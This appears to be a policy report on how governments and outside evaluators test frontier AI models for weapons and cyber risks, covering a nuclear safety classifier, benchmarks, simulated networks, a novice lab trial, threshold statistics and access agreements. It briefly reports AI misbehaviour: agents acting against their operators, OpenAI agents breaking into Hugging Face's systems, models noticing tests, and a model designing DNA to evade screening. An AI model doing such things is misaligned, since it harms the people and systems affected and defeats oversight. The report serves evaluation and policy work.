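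Even UK AISI does not write all of its evaluations itself. In November 2024 it offered a bounty for new evaluations from outsiders, and it has studied hacking tests with the security company Irregular, according to UK AISI's blog. CAISI has a fraction of UK AISI's funding, so it has even more reason to seek outside help.

### The nuclear classifier that NNSA and Anthropic built together

NNSA and Anthropic's joint project produced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. The classifier is a safeguard and does not measure a model's ability, but checking whether it worked required a test that neither organisation could easily have written alone.

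1. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. They did this in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.
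2. After about a year of this work, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that help to distinguish talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. NNSA supplied some example prompts. Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 synthetic prompts, meaning invented ones, some of them concerning and others harmless.
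5. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

NNSA could not share classified information, and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations. The synthetic prompts let them work together without doing either. An Anthropic spokesperson said privacy was the reason for creating the prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

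Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios reported the news in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* on 21 August 2025.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the test was small and contained a far higher share of weapons prompts than real use does. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of weapons prompts it missed. Those errors were 3.8% of all labels, so about 73% of the prompts must have been about weapons. That would leave only about 80 harmless prompts in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still get through 80 of them without a false alarm about one time in 20.

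If the true false-alarm rate is 1% and one conversation in 10,000 is concerning, then in a million conversations the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. A person or another program would have to sort through more than 100 false alarms for each real case caught.

The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current affairs. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no detection or false-alarm rate for that traffic.

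Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls the project "security theater". According to the institute's summary of her view, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This objection is strong if the danger is that a model will repeat a secret, but weaker if the danger is that it will combine published facts and help a user reason from them to something that is not public. NNSA's staff spent a year finding out what Claude could do and then helped to build a defence, which suggests that they saw some danger, but outsiders cannot tell how much without the findings.

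The arrangement also left Anthropic, the developer, to write most of the test for its own product. NNSA's check on the labels would catch a mislabeled prompt, but would be less likely to reveal that the test had left out a type of dangerous question. NNSA could reduce this problem by withholding some of its own prompts from Anthropic and running them itself. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, so other companies could repeat the process with NNSA.

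### Scale AI as CAISI's contractor

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that mainly provides training data for AI models. In February 2025 it became the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on CAISI's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale AI and CAISI work under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract that lets a federal agency and a company do research together.

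Most public information about the division of labour comes from Scale AI, whose account has changed. Scale originally announced that the government would create benchmarks and independent organisations would carry out the technical testing. *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which Scale published in May, describes the company as both building the benchmarks and running the tests, with the government supplying expertise and interpreting the results. Scale was also urging the government to commission more work of this kind, so it had a commercial reason to present the arrangement as a success.

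The partnership published its first benchmark, DualChem, on 28 October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and people with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry when the company asked where to start (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

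DualChem concentrates on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a process that makes a useful material but may also make a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered around half the questions correctly. The best answered about 67% correctly. The models often disagreed with experts about how risky a question was, and usually answered even after recognising that it could have a harmful use.

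That last result is not necessarily alarming, because a model that refused every such question would be useless to most chemists. A more troubling finding is that models did not refuse more often when they rated a question high in risk and low in benefit, although Scale's researchers had expected them to. This suggests that the models' judgements of risk had little influence on whether they refused.

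Scale also presents DualChem as a guide to how much uplift a novice could get. A set of questions for models gives only indirect evidence of this, because no novices take part. Scale's researchers have studied human novices separately, in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to AI models outperformed novices who had only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. The participants worked on computers, not in a laboratory.

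Scale argues that outside evaluators can work at the pace of the industry, but DualChem came out 20 months after the agreement. Upheavals at CAISI may have caused part of the delay, and Scale has hinted at other work that it cannot discuss, so the gap does not prove that Scale is slow. It still fits poorly with the company's claim that its proposed testing system could start "immediately".

The contractor model gives CAISI more staff without having to hire them, and it lets Scale reuse what it learns. Scale signed a similar agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025 (Scale AI, 2025). But if several governments rely on one company, they may end up with the same blind spots.

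### Benchmarks from outside researchers

A government can start fastest with a benchmark that already exists. Three have been especially influential in national security testing.

| Benchmark | Who made it | Contents | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), 2024 | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and university researchers | 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | xAI, for Grok 4 in 2025; the developer of Beam in 2026 |
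| Cybench, 2024 | A team led from Stanford University | 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions | CAISI, to compare American and Chinese models; Anthropic; xAI |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), 2025 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, with partners | 322 questions on practical laboratory problems, many with images | SecureBio, on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release in 2026; Anthropic; xAI |

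WMDP is the easiest to run. It leaves out sensitive questions so that the rest could be published, and it tests knowledge close to weapons work as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows a developer still using it in November 2026. The Beam team used all 408 chemistry questions. For each question, software recorded whichever of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. The model doesn't have to write a reply, so this method tests its knowledge even if it would refuse to help a user. The models in the comparison scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, while guessing would score 25%. The team acknowledged that the benchmark does not assess whether a model would give dangerous help in conversation.

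VCT is closer to the practical problem because its questions ask why an experiment went wrong or what a laboratory picture shows, which depends on experience that people rarely write down. A model must select every correct statement from a list and gets no credit for a partly correct selection, so guessing helps much less. When SecureBio introduced the test, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions within their own specialities. SecureBio reported in 2026 that an early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so this result does not establish that the model could guide somebody through making a weapon.

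Of the three, Cybench has the clearest record in government testing. In each task, the model must find a hidden piece of text, so software can check the answer without expert help. Both WMDP and Cybench are available in Inspect, so an agency can try them with very little coding. However, UK AISI now draws its headline cyber results mainly from its own tasks and simulated networks.

Public benchmarks are cheap, and anybody can check them for mistakes, but model developers can see them too. Fenkell argues that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely available ones, and this happens even when no developer is trying to cheat. Public benchmarks can also become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer measured progress. A low score on a good public benchmark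 is therefore more useful than a high one. If the tester made a serious effort, a low score is some evidence that the model lacks a skill, while a high score is mainly a reason to run harder private tests.

### What outside researchers can and cannot supply

Some of the most useful contributions from research institutions have been methods. METR popularised measuring a model by how long its tasks would take a skilled person, and UK AISI now tracks cyber capability this way. Ellison and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. Tasks that every model or no model solves are uninformative, and the method identifies the ones in between. A government could apply it to secret questions without showing them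 to RAND.

Researchers also have specialist knowledge that government testers might lack. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on four sets of biology questions, a test of which requests it refused and two sets of longer computer tasks. Three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. In one task, the model had to design fragments of viral DNA that would get past the checks DNA suppliers use. The model refused wholly or partly in 23% of attempts but typically still submitted a partly correct answer in those attempts, so counting refusals alone would have made it look safer than it was.

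SecureBio was fast, but not obviously faster than a well-staffed government team. UK AISI estimated in 2024 that it could finish a light round of automated tests in a few days, or in one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Research groups have a clearer advantage in their freedom to publish.

Research institutions usually lack both information about real threats and a secure place to handle it. The American national laboratories have closed computer networks, weapons data and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI models on one of these supercomputers, Venado. No ordinary university could offer a developer the same conditions for a classified test.

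The boundary isn't absolute. RAND runs research centres for the US government and employs people with security clearances. But researchers with clearances cannot publish what they learn from classified work, so an institution that takes on such work gives up some of the openness that made it useful.

Sharing the work also carries security risks. CSIS warns that each new partner or cloud connection gives attackers another way in, and that they may prefer the partner with the weakest protection. Likewise, if a government laboratory, a contractor and a university all hold copies of an answer key, a thief needs to break into only one of them. The nuclear project limited this risk because NNSA shared a list of indicators and some examples but withheld the secrets behind them. Governments could do the same in other fields, but the resulting tests would cover less than they know.

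### Grants, staff moves and payment by developers

UK AISI funds outside research as well as testing models itself. In October 2024 it invited researchers in universities, companies and civil society to apply for grants of up to £200,000. It also paid Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, to ask researchers how best to evaluate models' ability to automate AI research. This money helps create tests that the market would not pay for, but groups hoping for another grant may be slower to criticise UK AISI's own tests. The risk is smaller than with developers' money because UK AISI doesn't sell the models.

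Governments have ties to developers too. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes UK AISI's research partnership with Google DeepMind, which includes shared data and joint publications, and its closer work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. Beaumont, UK AISI's director, attributes developers' willingness to cooperate to the rigour of its tests. That may well be true, but a tester that depends on a company for access and research partners has something to lose from a harsh finding, even if the company doesn't pay it.

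People move between all these bodies. UK AISI recruited senior staff from DeepMind and Oxford in its first months. CAISI's Paul Christiano earlier founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team became METR. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. These moves spread very scarce skills, and banning them would leave governments with few people able to write a good test. But moving can also make testers more sympathetic to a former employer, or to one they hope to join. A sensible compromise would be to keep new recruits off tests of their former employer's models for a year or two, and to publish the rule.

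The most direct conflict arises when developers pay their evaluators, because a company can drop one that is too strict. Scale has several such ties. It works for leading model developers, it has built its own model for the defence market, and the Pentagon has paid it to work out how to test language models. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025 and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Fenkell's answer is that the government "has to be the one" to analyse the results and make policy. This is a partial safeguard, because officials can question a conclusion but may not notice what Scale left out if Scale wrote the questions and ran the tests.

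METR has a stricter policy and says it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing time. It therefore still depends on developers for access. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 does not mention who paid for the work. Its unflattering findings, such as the partly correct answers that followed refusals, are some evidence that OpenAI did not control the content. A sentence about funding in every such report would be easy to add and would let readers judge for themselves.

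The Federation of American Scientists wants an independent clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and handle their funding. If developers paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the work, no company could reward a lenient tester with another contract. The clearinghouse would itself need protection from industry influence, since its income would presumably come from developers. It would also have limited power over unreleased models as long as each developer could refuse access to the assigned evaluator.

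## Turning a threat into a test and a threshold

A test score helps a government only if the government can connect it to a particular attack. Test designers make this connection in five steps. They describe the attacker and the harm, identify the parts of the attack where the attacker now gets stuck, choose a kind of test for those parts, measure how people perform without the model, and set the score that will trigger action. Early mistakes affect every later step. For example, designers have no good way to choose the score if nobody has decided which attacker matters.

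### The attacker and the harm

"A terrorist uses AI to make a weapon" is too vague to test. Designers have to decide how much skill, money and time the attacker has, and which obstacles to assume the attacker has already overcome. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) chose a novice with very little laboratory experience who works without human help and wants to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. They assumed this person already had a well-equipped laboratory. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a similar assumption in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that the attacker has already entered and only has to take over.

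Such assumptions keep a test manageable, but they limit what the result can show. Success on "The Last Ones" is no evidence that a model could get into a company from outside.

UK AISI sorts the 70 cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* into four levels by the skill an attacker would need. Eighteen suit a person with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 call for roughly one to three years' experience in security, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. A government can look at the lower levels if it is worried about ordinary criminals, or at the top level if it is worried about a hostile state's hackers. The top level has the fewest tasks, so the evidence is most limited for the most capable attackers.

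How cautious the threshold should be depends partly on the harm an attack could cause. "The Last Ones" represents the takeover of an ordinary company's computers. A companion network, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places like factories and power stations. A government might reasonably act on a lower success rate on "Cooling Tower", because an attack on that equipment could injure people.

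### Where the attacker gets stuck

Most attacks need several things to go right. Suppose an attack has three independent steps, and the attacker has a 90% chance at two of them and a 10% chance at the third. The chance of completing all three is about 8%. A model that makes both easy steps certain raises this only to 10%. A model that improves only the hard step, to 50%, raises it to about 40%. A model could therefore score well on a test of the easy steps while adding very little danger.

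In cyberattacks, the hard step for AI models may now be avoiding detection. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 52% on evading detection, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%. It also failed against fully hardened targets. A government mainly concerned with well-defended organisations would probably learn more from harder evasion tests than from more vulnerability tests.

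Sometimes governments or companies have created the obstacle themselves. For example, restricting access to specialised AI tools for biology works only if people cannot easily rebuild the tools. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on tests of whether coding agents could re-create published tools of this kind from limited information. The question is narrow, but the results bear directly on whether the restriction is worth having.

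Even specialists can misjudge which steps novices will find hard. Hong and colleagues expected novices to struggle with growing cells in a laboratory, because it depends on manual skills that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of those without AI help succeeded. A test built around that step would have measured help with something many novices could already do. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested.

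### Four kinds of test

Designers then choose a test for the step that matters. The cheaper kinds are usually further from a real attack.

| Kind of test | Main costs | Realism | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Experts' time to write and check the questions; running them costs little | Low, because nobody has to act on the answers | The answer key may itself be dangerous, and a leak spoils the test |
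| Agent tasks | Building each task, then anything from cents to tens of dollars per attempt | Moderate, because the model does real work but on one isolated problem | Testers can publish harmless tasks, but solutions may end up in training data |
| Simulated networks | Months of expert work, then up to hundreds of dollars per run | High for the technical steps, lower for how defenders behave | A fictional network is fairly safe to describe; a copy of a real one is not |
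| Trials with people | Laboratory space, supervision and thousands of hours of participants' time | Highest for uplift, if the task is a good stand-in for the real one | Hard to run on classified material, because ordinary novices have no clearance |

Question sets are a quick first check, and many of the best come from outside researchers. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in technical language, yet readers treat a model's score as a prediction of how much it would help a novice. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

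In an agent task, such as those in Cybench, the model has to use tools to solve a practical problem. These tasks are still fairly cheap to run. UK AISI paid about $15 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6 for GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models always solved. In a similar comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost 28 cents per task.

A good agent task also records how far the model got. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Its 41 tasks are based on real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, and models earn credit for milestones on the way to full control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but never gained full control, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The overall score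 alone would not have shown that K3 lacked the ability an attacker would want most.

### "The Last Ones" and its successor

"The Last Ones" joins many such problems together in a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without any passwords, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It has to find vulnerabilities, steal login details and move from machine to machine. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It gives each model up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes) per run.

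In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos could not finish "Cooling Tower", but UK AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems. The failure is therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

A newer version of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had solved "The Last Ones", the best of them in 7 of 10 runs, according to CAISI. Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to release as an open-weight model, solved it in 1 of 10.

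UK AISI calculated that a full run of the test cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices, and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2. Building a network costs much more, so UK AISI has few of them, and it treats their results as weaker evidence than results from its larger set of short tasks. Failed runs are also hard to explain, because the model may lack a particular hacking skill or may be bad at sustaining a long plan.

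"The Last Ones" contains a planted route, has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. UK AISI has built harder networks since April, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as the hardest so far. Both Astra models solved it, although Engadget reported that UK AISI had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

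The mistake in Zero Energy's router changed the attacker's starting position as well as the difficulty. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes UK AISI as saying that it put the models in "a position of assumed compromise". UK AISI had meant to test an outsider but partly tested an intruder who already had a foothold. The next version will test the two starting positions separately. It may still be unlike most companies' networks because, as Help Net Security pointed out, Zero Energy runs entirely on the company's own premises and most organisations now rely on cloud services.

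### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of these tests shows what a person could do with the model's help. Hong and colleagues tested that in a physical laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

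Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus, using a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks.

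Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. When they pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

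The participants' habits may explain some of this. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes when helping people choose DNA and other materials. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Demonstration may teach manual skills better than text does. If so, a better model would help less than its test scores suggest.

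Zhang and colleagues had found that AI helped novices considerably with biology tasks done on computers. The two results are compatible if much of the difficulty is in the physical work.

The trial used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 arriving partway through. Developers had released stronger models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and their trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. The result is best read as a baseline for later trials. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped to fund the work and had a representative on its advisory board. The advance registration and blind assessment make it unlikely that the Forum's involvement influenced the main result.

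Repeating such a trial for every new model is unrealistic. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, which comes to about 22,600 hours of paid time, and staff and premises add to the cost. A government could run one every year or two and use cheaper tests in between to judge whether the last result still holds.

### Measuring what people can do

Testers need to compare a model's score with a human score, and the right comparison depends on the attacker. If the concern is a novice, they should compare the model with a novice who has an ordinary internet connection, as in Hong's trial. Outscoring expert virologists on a written test doesn't measure how much a model would help a beginner. For a skilled criminal group, testers might want to know how many days of expert work the model saves.

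Measuring human performance is slow, so testers often estimate it. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its short cyber tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. It has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, which take eight hours or more. The strongest models already solve nearly all the shorter tasks, so the tasks that best separate those models have the weakest human data. The 20-hour figure for "The Last Ones" is also an estimate.

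Hong's trial suggests caution about such estimates. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of people without AI would complete the central tasks, and a separate group of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12%. Only 6.6% did. Cyber experts may be better at judging their own field than biologists were at judging beginners, but a few more timed attempts would be an easy way to check.

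### What ten runs can settle

Suppose a government decides to act when a model would solve "The Last Ones" more than half the time. Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 runs, but another ten runs might have gone differently. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* runs, the ends of the interval are

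(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* is 1.96.

For 3 of 10, this becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and under the same conditions. The table applies it to several results.

| Network and model | Runs solved | 95% interval | Above or below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones": Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Unclear |
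| "The Last Ones": newer Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | Unclear |
| "The Last Ones": best model in CAISI's summer comparison | 7 of 10 | 40–89% | Unclear |
| "The Last Ones": Kimi K3, July | 1 of 10 | 2–40% | Below |
| Zero Energy: GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 | 76–100% | Above |

Ten runs are too few to show which side of the threshold either version of Mythos was on. They would show this only if a model succeeded at most once or at least nine times. The runs are also poor evidence that the newer version was better, because two versions with the same underlying success rate of 45% would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. UK AISI had better evidence that the model had improved, since the newer version had also solved "Cooling Tower" for the first time.

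More runs would narrow the interval. Nine successes in 30 runs would give an interval of 17% to 48%, entirely below the threshold, while 60 in 100 would give 50.2% to 69%, just above it. At $85 each, 100 runs would cost $8,500, which is small compared with the harm a wrong decision could do. Time is more likely than money to be the constraint, although testers can run several copies of a network at once.

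Testers can also run fewer trials where the answer is already clear. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. The paper behind the tool, *Knowing When to Stop*, reports that in a typical large evaluation the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. The method is more cautious with weak models, for which a rare success may matter most. This caution is sensible because a model that fails all ten runs could still have an underlying success rate of up to 28%.

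Some results will still be uncertain, so the government needs to decide in advance how to handle them. Under a cautious rule, it acts whenever the top of the interval is above 50%, so 3 successes in 10 runs are enough. Under a lenient rule, it acts only when the bottom is above 50%, so even 7 in 10 are too few. A developer that believes its model is safe has a reason to help with more runs under the cautious rule, because they would narrow the interval. Under the lenient rule, it benefits from allowing as few as possible.

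The 50% threshold is hard to justify when an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. In a network without defenders, the extra attempts cost only money. If a company monitors its systems, however, the first failure might expose the attacker, so a higher threshold would make more sense.

Trials with people have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a government would act if AI doubled a novice's chance of success. The range of 0.74 to 2.62 from Hong's trial includes both a doubling and no benefit. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Hong and colleagues add that there is no agreement on how much uplift is meaningful, so even with a larger trial, the government would still have to decide whether doubling is the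 right threshold.

### Setting the score too low or too high

A low threshold flags models that add little danger. Testers then spend scarce time on them, and developers delay products that would have been safe. These delays also hurt defenders, because a model that finds software flaws can help people repair them. De Mooy reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was in restricted release for two weeks, with about 100 organisations approved for access under unpublished criteria. Researchers and small firms are the least likely to get this kind of access.

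If the threshold is too high, a government may first learn of the danger from an attack. This is worse if nobody can undo the release. The developer of a hosted model can tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. An open-weight release permanently removes these options, as UK AISI points out, because people keep their own copies. That is a good reason to set a lower threshold for open-weight models, even though they also benefit researchers and organisations that need to keep their data private.

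If an unprotected release of a dangerous model would do 50 times as much damage as an unnecessary delay, a government should act once it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 50, or 2%. Nobody knows the true ratio, and restricting a model may not prevent all the damage. But writing down a rough figure makes officials state their assumptions, which others can then dispute.

Crossing a threshold can lead to a response short of a ban. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would make the model available but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first, then expand access for defenders. A government could similarly set a low threshold for further testing and a higher one for restrictions. A false alarm at the low threshold would then lead to some extra testing instead of preventing a launch.

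Some laws and bills set the threshold by the amount of computing used to train a model, instead of testing its abilities at this stage. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ basic calculations. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill before Congress, uses 10²⁶, as did SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill. A developer knows this number before training starts, so it can plan easily. De Mooy considers the number a screen rather than a definition of risk, because more efficient methods and further training after the main run can make a model more capable without taking it over the threshold. Using computing to decide which models to test, then basing decisions on the test results, avoids the worst of this problem.

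A capability threshold also has to specify the conditions of the test. When UK AISI ran its suite of short cyber tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest tasks, but it solved that task on every attempt when UK AISI removed the limit. The same model could fall on either side of a threshold that did not specify the token limit. The threshold should also name the model version, since Mythos Preview improved within weeks without a new name. An assessment of one version should expire when the developer trains the model further.

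### When the threshold is secret

The United States has chosen a classified process for cyber, in which the director of the NSA determines what counts as a covered frontier model. Secrecy is useful here because, if a published threshold mentioned a particular defence, enemies would learn that officials thought it important and expected AI to break it.

Keeping the threshold secret most obviously hurts developers, who cannot predict which models the government will review. Without publishing the exact threshold, the government could publish the categories of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, as De Mooy proposes. This seems right for most cases. A category such as "can take over a corporate network without human help" gives developers a fair idea of whether their models will be reviewed, without giving an enemy useful information.

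Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to know when officials set the threshold. If officials choose it after seeing a model's score, they can put it on whichever side of the score suits them. They may also have good reasons to move it, such as a new defence that makes an old attack less dangerous. If they filed a dated copy of the threshold with an inspector general or a congressional committee before testing began, someone with clearance could check whether it later changed, and nothing would have to be published.

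De Mooy also wants the government to give developers a written explanation of its decision, with only narrow omissions for security, and to let them appeal to a different authority. For a disputed cyber result, the most useful part of that explanation would often be how many runs the testers made, how many succeeded, how large the budget was and which version they tested. The government could share these facts with the developer in most cases without revealing any tasks, and it could publish its rule for uncertain results.

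## Getting access to the models

Anyone can test a model that is already on the market. Testing an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, requires the developer's help, and the access the developer grants limits what the test can establish.

### What a tester can conclude at each level

The table lists four common levels of access. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it behaves.

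| What the tester gets | What the tester can find out | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What a customer can get the product to do | Whether a failure reflects weak ability or working safeguards |
| Version with safeguards reduced or removed | The model's underlying ability | Whether the released product's safeguards will hold |
| Internal reasoning | Why the model succeeded or failed, and whether it noticed it was in a test | Anything the model does not write down |
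| Weights | What a thief, or any user of an open-weight model, could do after retraining it | How the developer trained it, without the company's records |

If a commercial model refuses all 20 of a tester's requests to exploit a software flaw, the tester can't tell whether it has the skill to do so. If the developer then supplies a version without safeguards and it succeeds 15 times, the model has the skill and the safeguards were blocking it. If that version also fails, its written reasoning (often called its chain of thought) may show why. The model might have misunderstood the flaw, or found the right method but run out of computing time, in which case more time would probably change the result.

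Some non-profit evaluators have had the third level of access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the raw chains of thought. METR was studying whether AI agents might act against the companies using them, rather than how much the models could help an attacker.

Even full access to a finished model may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. The post's main example is an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before outsiders usually test.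 Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit from more of it, but its point about timing also applies to security agencies, since a spy could steal a model while the developer is still using it only internally.

### The American agreements

CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed the first two agreements, memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to each company's major new models before and after release, and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer.

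CAISI partly closed the second gap on 5 May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST announced that CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not specify which terms had changed. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements, although it had just given METR access to its internal models.

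The more than 40 completed evaluations cited in the announcement include tests run both before and after release. Some of the models were still unreleased in May, so CAISI was getting early access, but the total doesn't show how often it finished an evaluation early enough to influence a launch.

The agreements also allow for testing in classified settings. This requires more from a developer than giving CAISI an account on the company's own servers. If the model runs on a closed government network, the developer's engineers may not be able to see how the government is using it or fix it when it breaks. The developer also has to trust the government to protect a copy of its most valuable product. But testers can then use classified material that they could not send to a company's servers.

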